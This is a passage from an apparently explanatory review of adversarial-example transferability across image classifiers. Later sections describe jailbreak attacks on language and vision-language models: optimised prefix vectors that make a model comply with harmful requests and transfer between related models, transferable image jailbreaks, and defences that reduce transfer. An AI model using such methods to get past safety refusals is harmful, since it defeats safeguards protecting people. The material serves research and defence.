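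Two controls support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against the shifted labels, it was only 16.2 per cent accurate, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content. They then repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. The results reversed, with 5.8 per cent accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5 per cent on the shifted ones.

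Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but its size varies. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, also used a ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10. They measured 46.8 per cent with random labels and 21.9 per cent with systematic ones. The systematic result is about half the original one, but still well above what visible content alone would give.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned what the experiment shows. He trained a model on unperturbed images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the normal test set. He concluded that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that the new model picks up the old one's features, and said that this was their hypothesis. For example,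 if a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse in a field "frog". A second model can learn the same association from that error, and the association helps it recognise real frogs. If the first model's errors came from patterns that predicted nothing in real images, the second model would learn nothing useful from them.

The formal definition of a non-robust feature allows cases that the experiment excludes. Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) points out that a robust, useful feature becomes "non-robust" when a fragile term that predicts nothing is added to it, because an attack can reverse the sum by changing only the useless term. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that their results rule it out as the explanation. With systematic labels, the attack would flip the useless term and leave the useful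 one paired with the wrong class, so the new network would fail on unaltered images.

### Does learning from the perturbations go with being fooled by them?

The earlier experiment used one kind of network to show that perturbations contain useful features. To connect those features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the systematically relabelled set made with the ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinarily trained networks of the same five architectures. Architectures that classified unaltered images more accurately after training on the relabelled set were also fooled more often. The same relation appeared when they counted only targeted successes.

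The paper's text describes the accuracy as predictive of transfer but gives no correlation coefficient, and five points could not establish a precise one. Architectural similarity could also explain both, since a network built much like a ResNet-50 might learn more easily from its perturbations and share its weaknesses for some other reason, such as aligned gradients. The result is still more informative than a comparison of finished models, because it uses what an architecture learns in one training run to predict how another network of that architecture responds to attack.

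### Adversarial examples that neither transfer nor teach

If non-robust features cause transfer, perturbations without them should fail both to transfer and to teach a new network. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such perturbations. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the source and ten more from different random weights. He then replaced the usual targeted PGD step with

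xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − α · [ ∇ₓL_s(xᵢ, t) + averageₖ ∇ₓLₖ(xᵢ, y) ] )

L_s is the source's loss, and Lₖ is the loss of the k-th of the ten other networks. The first gradient moves the image towards the target class t on the source. The second keeps the other networks' confidence in the correct class y high. Nakkiran reasoned that ordinary PGD towards "plane" might give a picture of a dog a slight blue tint, since planes often appear against the sky, and that any network could use the tint as evidence of a plane. The second gradient should remove such changes.

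He tested the finished examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack, then repeated the systematic relabelling experiment with them. The budgets were 8/255 in the L∞ norm and 2.5 in the L2 norm. Results are percentages, and the first two columns count only predictions of the target class.

| Perturbation | Success on source | Success on new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | Same, shifted labels |
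|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran concluded that adversarial examples can also be "bugs", quirks of one trained network that don't reflect anything in the data. PGD happens to find perturbations that use features of the data, but there are also many perturbations specific to one network.

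Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed otherwise. They had argued that fixing a network's bugs would not remove all adversarial examples, because some come from useful features. They also saw Nakkiran's results as support for their account of transfer, because a new network learned nothing from the perturbations that didn't transfer. When they added his perturbations to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell close to the existing trend.

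This reply is persuasive about transfer, because the account would have had a serious problem if new networks had learned from perturbations that never fooled them. But the second gradient in Nakkiran's attack may also strengthen features of the correct class. In the relabelled set, these features come with the shifted label, which would push the new network further towards that label. His 2.5 per cent figure may therefore reflect added evidence for the original class as well as missing evidence for the target. Random relabelling would be a cleaner test, since the strengthened features would have almost no correlation with the new labels.

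The results for ordinary PGD also qualify Engstrom and colleagues' reply that networks trained on their systematic set learn the non-robust features more than the robust ones. That was true of their own set and of Nakkiran's L2 version, but in his L∞ version the network scored higher on the shifted labels, by 40.4 to 23.7 per cent. How strongly networks prefer non-robust features to robust ones seems to depend on how the perturbations are made.

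Nakkiran also showed that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features. He made images that were all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10 per cent of them the wrong label. Black and white pixels differ by 2 in this task, and a simple linear classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels. Nakkiran did not test whether these adversarial examples transfer between separately trained networks. If they do, transfer must have a cause other than non-robust features in the data.

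### Same mistakes and different mistakes

If a perturbation contains features of the class "frog", a second network that uses those features should also predict "frog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* by separating two kinds of transfer. The victim network makes the same mistake if it predicts the same wrong class as the source network, and a different mistake if it predicts another wrong class. They counted only images that both networks classified correctly and whose perturbed versions the source misclassified.

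The experiments used one-step and ten-step attacks on three ten-class datasets, with L2 budgets of 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and 5.0 for the larger images of STL-10. Most of the victims' errors were the same mistakes the source networks made. Across pairs of networks, the rate of these shared mistakes had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate. Shared mistakes were also more common when the networks' decision boundaries were closer together, with a correlation stronger than −0.90 between their rate and the distance. It is therefore hard to tell from this evidence whether shared features or nearby boundaries explain transfer.

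Even nearly identical networks sometimes made different mistakes on the same adversarial example. On STL-10, different mistakes made up about 20 per cent of cases under a targeted one-step attack when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. They also occurred when a network was compared with earlier versions of itself. Larger perturbations produced more same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

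Waseda and colleagues explain this by supposing that a perturbation can contain features of several classes. If an altered cat has features of both "dog" and "frog", one network may give more weight to the dog features and another to the frog features. To show that such mixtures are possible, they computed perturbations that each pushed two networks towards different random classes. This worked on over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. They then relabelled the perturbed images twice, once with each network's target class, and trained new networks on each version.

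For two ResNet-18 networks with the same initial weights, new networks trained on the first set of labels reached 50 to 54 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, and those trained on the second reached about 59 per cent. The perturbations therefore contained usable features of both classes. The test failed for one other combination, in which the perturbations pushed a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 apart. A new ResNet-18 learned nothing from the VGG-16's labels and scored 10.2 per cent, although a new VGG-16 reached 71.0 per cent. A failed training run could explain this, since the ResNet-18 reached 53.7 per cent in the equivalent test on STL-10.

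The experiment shows that an attacker can deliberately put features of two classes into one perturbation. It doesn't show that ordinary attacks produce such perturbations, or that mixed features are why ordinary attacks cause different mistakes. The labels were also random, so robust features may have contributed to the accuracies. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether there are other causes.

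They also predicted that a perturbation computed on several networks would contain mainly features that those networks share, and so would cause different mistakes less often. They tested this with targeted attacks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with VGG-16 as the victim. The percentages below are shares of the examples that fooled ResNet-18.

| Source | Examples that fooled ResNet-18 | VGG-16 correct | Different mistake | Same mistake |
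|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 85.3 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 64.9 | 7.2 | 28.0 |

The share of same mistakes among these examples tripled. Waseda and colleagues report that the number of different mistakes fell from 250 to 216, but the share of different mistakes rose slightly because far fewer examples fooled ResNet-18 in the second attack. The prediction holds better for VGG-16's errors alone, where the share of different mistakes fell from 37 to 20 per cent.

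### Do other training methods learn the same features?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful in general or only to networks trained with class labels. Using another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues' paper, they paired each training image with an unrelated image and changed the unrelated image slightly until both produced similar activations in an ordinary network's last hidden layer. They gave the changed image the training image's label, so the information in it that helps predict the label should come mainly from non-robust features. For comparison, they made a second set using an adversarially trained network, whose features should be robust.

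Li and colleagues then trained networks on both sets by four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised. Contrastive learning matches two altered views of one image, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. To measure how much class information each network's features contained, they trained a linear classifier on them. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy for the same method with the original images, and took the lowest ratio over the four methods. On CIFAR-10, this was 0.79 for the robust set and 0.31 for the non-robust set. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method rather than real features of the images.

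That conclusion may be too strong, because the test puts faint patterns at a disadvantage. The visible content of each image in the non-robust set comes from an unrelated picture. Self-supervised methods train without labels, so nothing in their training singles out the faint pattern that predicts the class. Contrastive learning also crops and recolours images heavily, which might erase a small perturbation. The features could still be real properties of the data, even if these methods don't learn them.

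Transfer, however, depends only on whether two networks learn the same features. Li and colleagues computed adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 4/255 on networks from all four training methods. The examples transferred well between ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Features showed a similar pattern. The researchers built perturbations from a contrastive network's features, starting from random noise, and trained other networks on them. Another contrastive network reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, while a network trained with labels reached only 18.7 per cent.

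Part of the barrier comes from the attack's loss. In one test, perturbations computed with the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. A simpler loss, which pushed the image's features away from their original values, reduced it to 33.2 per cent. The barrier may also shrink with larger perturbation budgets. At a budget four times as large, Naseer and colleagues' generators produced targeted examples that transferred from a self-supervised source to networks trained with labels.

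### Are non-robust features separate from visible ones?

The account so far treats robust and non-robust features as distinct. Springer and colleagues propose that many non-robust features are "entangled" with robust ones, meaning that they are small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Alternatively, non-robust features could be artefacts of the dataset, unrelated to anything a person would recognise.

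They trained a network on perturbed, relabelled images, so that it learned mainly non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the first network should do no better than chance. With random relabelling, it classified 21 to 23 per cent of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images correctly, depending on how robust the adversarially trained network was. With systematic relabelling, which controls for leaked robust features, it scored 11 to 14 per cent.

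Springer and colleagues treat the systematic result as a lower bound, because any robust features the network learned would point to the wrong class. Even so, accuracy a few points above the 10 per cent expected from guessing is weak evidence. Their results on nine groups of ImageNet classes look stronger, at 22 to 24 per cent, but the chance level there is 11 per cent only if the groups are equally common.

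Entanglement would explain how two accurate networks can learn from the same visible pattern and still share few adversarial examples. For instance, one might rely on a dog's nose and the other on its fur. The idea also led Springer and colleagues to predict that slightly robust source models would produce examples that transfer better, and their experiments confirmed this. If some perturbations contain fragments of visible patterns, it is less surprising that Elsayed and colleagues could influence hurried human viewers with adversarial images.

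### What the account predicts and what it only accommodates

The shared-features account predicts that a network trained on perturbations computed on another network can learn something true about unaltered images. The boundary account does not predict this, because two models' boundaries could coincide without reflecting useful patterns. The linear account is harder to distinguish from the shared-features account. In a linear model, the gradient consists of the weights, so a second model trained on perturbations labelled with their target classes would learn those same weights. Both accounts therefore predict Ilyas and colleagues' main result, but only theirs attributes it to fragile patterns in the data.

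The shared-features explanation also predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset, since both halves contain the same patterns. It predicts that transfer will fail on Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits, where one model could use a pattern that the other could not. Finally, it predicts that adversarially trained models will resist transferred examples, because adversarial training penalises a network for relying on any pattern that an attacker can reverse.

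Ilyas and colleagues' version of the account leads one to expect that two networks fooled by the same adversarial example will make the same mistake. Waseda and colleagues accounted for different mistakes by adding that networks weigh features differently, but they did so after seeing the results. Low transfer rates between transformers and convolutional networks can likewise be attributed to the networks having learned different features, but this explains nothing unless someone measures the features separately. Researchers could use the relabelling experiment to do this by training a transformer on a ResNet's relabelled perturbations, using its accuracy on unaltered images to predict the transfer rate, and only then running the attack.

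The shared-features account also does not predict how large a perturbation must be before it transfers, or why one network's examples fool a second network more often than the second's fool the first. It attributes adversarial examples to the data and does not explain how networks store these features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) disputes this emphasis on the data and attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions.

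## Do similar internal representations explain transfer?

Two networks can rely on the same patterns in the data and still store them differently. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in this space: the point moves in that direction as the feature gets stronger. In work presented at ICML 2026, Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to the angles between these directions.

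### Three classes in two dimensions

If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, their directions can all be at right angles, and one feature can change without affecting the rest. Many layers have fewer dimensions than features. ResNet-18, for example, has to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, so its class directions must overlap. This overlap is called superposition, and it means that raising one feature also changes others.

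A small case adapted from the paper's appendix shows how this produces an adversarial example. Each input consists of three numbers, the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network assigns each class a direction in two dimensions, multiplies it by the evidence for that class, and adds the results to get a point. It then scores each class by the dot product of that point with the class's direction. Networks A and B both use (1, 0) for class 1 and (0, 1) for class 2. For class 3, A uses (0.71, −0.71) and B uses (−0.71, 0.71). An attacker starts with the input (0.5, 0.6, 0), whose correct class is 2, and raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.1.

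| Network | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 before | Scores after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.60, −0.07 | 0.57, 0.53, 0.03 |
| B | 0.50, 0.60, 0.07 | 0.43, 0.67, 0.17 |

Class 2 still has the most evidence, but A now predicts class 1. A's direction for class 3 points partly along class 1's direction and partly against class 2's, so the extra evidence for class 3 raises A's score for class 1 and lowers its score for class 2. In B, the same evidence lowers the score for class 1 and raises the score for class 2, which widens the margin of the correct prediction. The adversarial example therefore doesn't transfer, although both networks classify the original input correctly.

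The best perturbation for any such network follows from a short calculation. Let W be the encoder, the matrix that turns the input into activations, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the class vectors that turn activations into scores. A perturbation δ changes the gap between the scores of classes k and j by (wₖ − wⱼ) · Wδ. For a fixed L2 length, this is largest when

δ ∝ Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

For an attack from class 2 to class 1, the formula gives (1, −1, 1.41) for A and (1, −1, −1.41) for B. These vectors are perpendicular, so the best perturbation for either network leaves the other network's gap between the two classes unchanged.

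Suppose that a second network differs from the first only by a rotation Q, so its encoder is QW and its class vectors are Qw₁, Qw₂ and so on. A rotation satisfies QᵀQ = I, so (QW)ᵀQ(wₖ − wⱼ) reduces to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), and the two networks have the same best perturbation. This is almost obvious for a linear network, since the rotated network gives every input the same scores and must share every adversarial example. But it shows that transfer depends on the angles between directions, not on the directions themselves.

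The vector Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) is also the input gradient of the gap between the two scores. Superposition is therefore a possible reason for two networks' gradients to align, rather than a rival to the gradient alignment account.

### When do separate training runs produce the same angles?

Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on larger versions of this task, all with accuracy above 95 per cent. The perturbations PGD found closely matched those the formula predicts, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with zero for random directions. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

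They then varied how evidence for different classes was correlated in the data. In one condition, the evidence for each class appeared independently. In a second, each class had a partner, and evidence for the two tended to appear together. In a third, the classes formed a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes often appeared together. A network has a reason to put features that often occur together at right angles, so that they don't interfere with each other. Stronger correlations should therefore leave a network less freedom in how it arranges its features. The researchers compared 45 pairs of networks in each condition, with different random seeds within each pair.

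| Correlations in the inputs | Similarity of angles | Adversarial examples that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% (± 5) |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% (± 18) |
| Global (ring) | 0.92 | 98% (± 11) |

The middle column gives the correlation between two networks' angles, measured as cosines, for six classes in two dimensions. Standard deviations are in brackets.

Changing the correlations changes the inputs as well as the angles, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the angles as the cause. It does show that two accurate, vulnerable networks can share almost no adversarial examples even when they differ only in their random seed. For image classifiers, by contrast, Mahmood and colleagues found that about 86 per cent of a ResNet's adversarial examples fooled a separately trained copy. If the superposition account is right, natural images must constrain the angles about as tightly as the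 ring did. Weaker correlations might not be enough in larger networks, since with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, paired correlations gave a similarity of only 0.25, compared with 0.17 for independent inputs.

### Tests on vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same structure in image classifiers by training vision transformers from scratch with a narrow layer just before the class scores. One attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The class vectors should predict such side effects, with a class's score rising if its vector points in the direction from the truck vector to the car vector and falling if it points the opposite way.

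For each successful attack at ε = 2/255, the researchers correlated these predictions with the effects implied by each score's input gradient, excluding the original and new classes. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

The test itself produces some of this correlation, because a two-dimensional layer leaves an attack few ways to move the activations, and a successful attack has to move them roughly along the difference between the two class vectors. The layer cut the transformer's accuracy to 58.7 per cent, but this drop did not produce the correlation, because a ResNet-50 with the same layer kept 94.5 per cent accuracy and had a correlation of 0.80.

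Networks can also enter this regime without a narrow layer. Increasing weight decay reduced the effective dimensionality of the transformer's activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The angles between class vectors were similar across random seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. Without this consistency, the account could not explain transfer. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. But the experiments in the main text cover only the structure of attacks and its consistency across seeds, and neither the main text nor the appendix gives transfer rates between image classifiers. The evidence linking shared angles to shared adversarial examples therefore comes only from the small linear networks.

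One result in the appendix suggests a sharper test of whether the angles in the last layer govern transfer. When the researchers fine-tuned a transformer already pretrained on 14 million images, the arrangement of class vectors varied at random from run to run. They suggest that a network with nearly perfect accuracy no longer confuses similar classes, so nothing pulls those classes together. If the angles govern transfer, adversarial examples should transfer poorly between these fine-tuned networks. If the examples transfer well anyway, the earlier layers, which all the networks inherited from the same pretrained model, must matter more.

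### Perturbing the input and perturbing the activations

An attacker with access to a network's internals can also perturb its activations directly. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that such representation-space attacks usually fail on other networks, even where input attacks do transfer.

Their argument starts with a network f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of activations and w turns it into a score. A second network uses the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, for some invertible matrix Q, and so computes exactly the same function. Its scores under the two kinds of attack are

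input: Qᵀw · Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

activations: Qᵀw · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ

The first line is the original network's score on the same perturbed input, so every input attack transfers. In the second line, the attack's effect changes from w · δ to w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best perturbation for the first network, the ratio of the new effect to the original is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is 1/√H, where H is the number of activations. With 512 activations, the typical size is about 0.04, and the probability that the ratio's magnitude exceeds 0.2 is less than one in ten thousand.

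The derivation explains why attacks on activations fail, but not why attacks on inputs succeed. It assumes that the two networks compute the same function everywhere, including on perturbed images. Separately trained classifiers agree on most ordinary images, but a theory of transfer has to explain whether they also agree on perturbed ones.

Gupta and colleagues tested their claim on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in random seed. They computed a single perturbation to make the source networks assign 20 images of one class to a target class. Perturbations added to the images succeeded about as often on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to a layer's activations still worked on the source networks but rarely on new ones. The first layer they tried was a partial exception, perhaps because representations have not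 diverged much that early in the network. Using up to seven source networks together made no apparent difference.

The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in the L∞ norm. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget was about eight times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which would be large enough for a visible pattern of the target class. The failure on activations is also not very surprising, because nothing in training makes an activation in one network correspond to the same-numbered activation in another.

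A further experiment shows that the failure to transfer depends on this mismatch in internal representations. The researchers fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. To attack one model, they put 80 extra vectors before the unchanged vectors representing the prompt and optimised the extra vectors to make the model comply with harmful requests. These vectors often worked as well on the other copies, whose internal representations had cosine similarities above 0.9. Vectors optimised in the same way almost always failed to transfer between language models from different companies, whose cosine similarities were below 0.05.

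### Images shown to vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text. In a common design, a vision encoder processes the image, a projector converts the result into a form that a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. An image jailbreak is an image that leads a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In 2024, two research groups tried to make image jailbreaks that transfer between models, but both largely failed, even with images computed on eight models together.

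Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a perturbation of the language model's activations. All the models can receive the same text, but each model's projector turns images into activations differently. In their tests, models with different projectors represented the same images differently just after the projector. Text jailbreaks computed on two models transferred to others, although success ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the model attacked. Perturbations also transferred when the researchers skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the activations that enter the language model.

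The theorem doesn't show that dissimilar projectors cause these failures. The models all take images as input, as image classifiers do, and by the derivation above, models that compute the same function share every input attack, whatever their projectors do. The failures must therefore mean that the functions the models compute from image to output differ on perturbed images. Dissimilar projectors may be the reason for that difference.

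*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) points to other causes. It reports image jailbreaks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to cross-entropy loss, which gave the source model a spiky loss surface and led the attack to overfit to that model. A smoother loss and a restricted space of perturbations greatly improved transfer.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied perturbations that corrupt a model's answers about an image rather than jailbreak the model. It found that different models rely on different parts of the same image. The most important 20% of the image for LLaVA overlapped with the most important 20% for a common vision encoder by only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, about what two random selections would give. Concentrating the perturbation on regions that match a caption of the image improved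 transfer, including to commercial models.

So image attacks on these models can transfer, and at least some of the earlier failures were due to the attack methods. This leaves fewer failures that dissimilar representations might explain.

### Does measured similarity predict transfer?

If shared representations cause transfer, a measure of similarity between two networks should predict how often their adversarial examples transfer. A popular measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of inputs, it measures how similar each pair's representations are within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities. The score runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when either network's representations are rotated. Such rotations don't affect input attacks either, so CKA is a reasonable choice for studying those, but it is a poor one for attacks on activations. Gupta and colleagues compared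 separately developed language models and found some pairs with a CKA as high as 0.99 but cosines near zero.

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested the prediction on 20 convolutional image classifiers and 14 attacks. The CKA scores covered a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57. Similarity seemed related to transfer for AlexNet and for the VGG and DenseNet networks, but not for the ResNets or RegNets. The relation did not hold across all the networks for any single attack. A second score, which compared only layers at similar relative depths, did not predict transfer any better.

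A decision tree that used the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network was more successful. It predicted the transfer rate with an error close to zero for two groups of attacks. But the average transfer rates in those groups were all between 92 and 94 per cent, with standard deviations of about 3 points, so always predicting the average would also have given a tiny error. The tree didn't predict transfer well for any other group.

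The study's transfer rates are odd. Targeted PGD succeeded on other networks 75 per cent of the time and untargeted PGD only 46 per cent, the reverse of what other studies find. Attacks succeeded on average 87 per cent of the time on the networks they were computed for, yet several exceeded that rate on other networks. The study may have counted successes in an unusual way, and if so, its results are weak evidence about transfer in either direction.

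*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* nevertheless bases a testing method on these results. It recommends attacking a new model from some source models with a CKA above about 0.55 and others below about 0.35, to cover different kinds of adversarial example. Using varied sources is sensible whether or not CKA predicts transfer, but the paper adds no measurements to support these thresholds.

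The evidence from language models is more striking but also more contradictory. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) proposes that jailbreaks transfer more often between models that agree on which prompts are most alike. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) used CKA to measure how similarly 13 models from three families represent harmful prompts. For pairs of models within a family, the rank correlation between CKA and jailbreak transfer success was 0.91. For pairs from different families, it was −0.34, so jailbreaks tended to transfer less successfully between more similar models. Three other similarity measures showed the same reversal. Models in the same family have similar designs and probably similar training data, either of which could increase both similarity and transfer without one causing the other.

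Changing a model's representations is a better test of whether similarity causes transfer than comparing finished models. Wertheizer and colleagues trained models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, and the success of transferred jailbreaks against one of them, Mistral, fell from 36 to 1.1 per cent. However, the full training method also pushed the models towards refusing harmful requests. Reducing similarity alone nearly eliminated successful jailbreaks too, but when applied strongly enough to do so, it damaged the models' ordinary answers, so some attacks may have failed because the models could no longer write coherently. The full method also made most attacks computed directly on the defended models less effective, so it seems to have made the models harder to attack in general as well as less similar to the other model.

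## Which source models produce examples that transfer?

Similarity scores compare two networks, but an attacker often has access to only one, the source. The attacker can choose this network and how to train it, and both choices greatly affect transfer. In one set of CIFAR-10 experiments, changing only how a ResNet-18 was trained raised the average transfer rate of its adversarial examples from 19 to 98 per cent.

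### Simple and complex sources

Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of each of five learning algorithms for their experiments on digits and malware. The simpler version had stronger regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting the details of its training set. For the small neural networks that classified digits, for example, they set weight decay to 0.01 in the simpler version and to zero in the more complex one. They chose the settings so that both versions had similar accuracy on unaltered images.

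For all five algorithms, the simpler version produced examples that transferred better. The published significance levels imply that, for every algorithm, it did better in all ten repetitions on digits and in at least nine of ten on malware. On digits, the simpler sources did about as well when trained on a fifth as many images.

Demontis and colleagues explain this by the variability of the loss surface. They retrained each source on ten different samples of the data and measured how much its loss at the same input varied:

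V(x, y) = E[ L_s(x, y)² ] − ( E[ L_s(x, y) ] )²

E is the average over the training samples. Suppose ten copies of a simple model give a perturbed digit losses between 1.8 and 2.2, while ten copies of a complex model give it losses from 0.1 to 4. An attack on the complex model uses only one copy and finds a point where that copy's loss happens to be high. A model trained on other data may have a low loss at that point and classify the digit correctly. In the experiments, examples from sources with a more variable loss transferred less well than examples from simpler versions of the same algorithm.

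"Simple" here means strongly regularised, not small, so the result doesn't rank networks by their number of layers. V and the size of the gradient can be compared only between models that use the same learning algorithm.

### Slightly robust sources

Strong regularisation made these models both harder to fool and better sources. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon tested whether adversarial training does the same, using ResNet-50 networks trained this way with different L2 budgets. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs towards random target classes with Zhao, Liu and Larson's 300-step attack, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the percentage of images that victim models assigned to the target class. The first column of results is an average over eight ordinary convolutional networks.

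| Loss | Source's training budget | Convolutional networks | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.1 | 53.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 61.2 | 29.9 | 19.9 |
| Logit | 0 | 43.2 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Logit | 0.1 | 72.6 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| Logit | 1 | 57.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

CLIP is a transformer trained to match photographs with captions, without ImageNet's labels. Examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never made CLIP predict the target class, but examples from the most robust source in the table did so for more than a quarter of images.

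A training budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, would change each value by less than a tenth of one grey level, whereas the attack could change each value by 16. Springer and colleagues identify 0.1 as the best budget against convolutional victims, and with the logit loss it is clearly better than 1. With cross-entropy, however, the source trained with a budget of 1 does better on average, so the best budget depends on the attack as well as the source. The best sources against transformers are also more robust than the best sources against convolutional networks. With still larger training budgets, success against ordinary victims continued to fall.

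For victims adversarially trained with a budget of 3, however, examples from ordinary sources hardly transferred, and success rose as the source became more robust.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust source ignores many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks use, so an attack on that source doesn't change them. They also found that perturbations from slightly robust networks could produce similar changes in the last hidden layer of every ordinary network they tested. Perturbations from ordinary networks were much less effective at this, which suggests that each ordinary network relies on features that only some of the others share.

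### Smoothness against gradient alignment

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the peak to two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes the source model smoother, which helps transfer, but it makes the model's gradients less aligned with those of ordinary models, which hinders transfer. Smoothness and gradient alignment both appear in the *TRS* bounds.

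They measured smoothness by the largest curvature of the loss around an unaltered image, averaged over many images. Adversarial training lowers this curvature because of the loss it minimises. With a training budget of ρ, that loss is

max L(x + δ, y) = L(x, y) + [ max L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ]

where the maximum is over all perturbations of length up to ρ. If the loss has a local minimum at x, its gradient there is zero and the bracket is approximately κρ²/2, where κ is the largest curvature. Training therefore penalises curvature in proportion to the square of the budget.

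Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Curvature fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off, while gradient alignment with ordinary victim models kept falling. Transfer would therefore improve at first and then decline once the source models stopped getting much smoother.

Adversarial training changes both quantities, so we cannot tell from its peak which one matters. To separate them, the researchers compared other training methods. Three alter the data. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels, Cutout masks parts of an image, and label smoothing gives every wrong class a small share of the label. The other three leave the data unchanged. Input-gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, Jacobian regularisation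 does the same for the logits, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly.

The table shows the cosine similarity between the source's gradients and those of an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, then the success rate (%) of untargeted PGD at 8/255, averaged over four victim models for each dataset. For the data-altering methods, the success rates come from the strongest version of each, but the cosines may come from versions of a different strength.

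| Training of the source | Cosine | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 81.1 | 27.1 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 19.1 | 7.9 |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 52.9 | 8.6 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 65.4 | 23.2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.139 | 86.9 | 58.1 |
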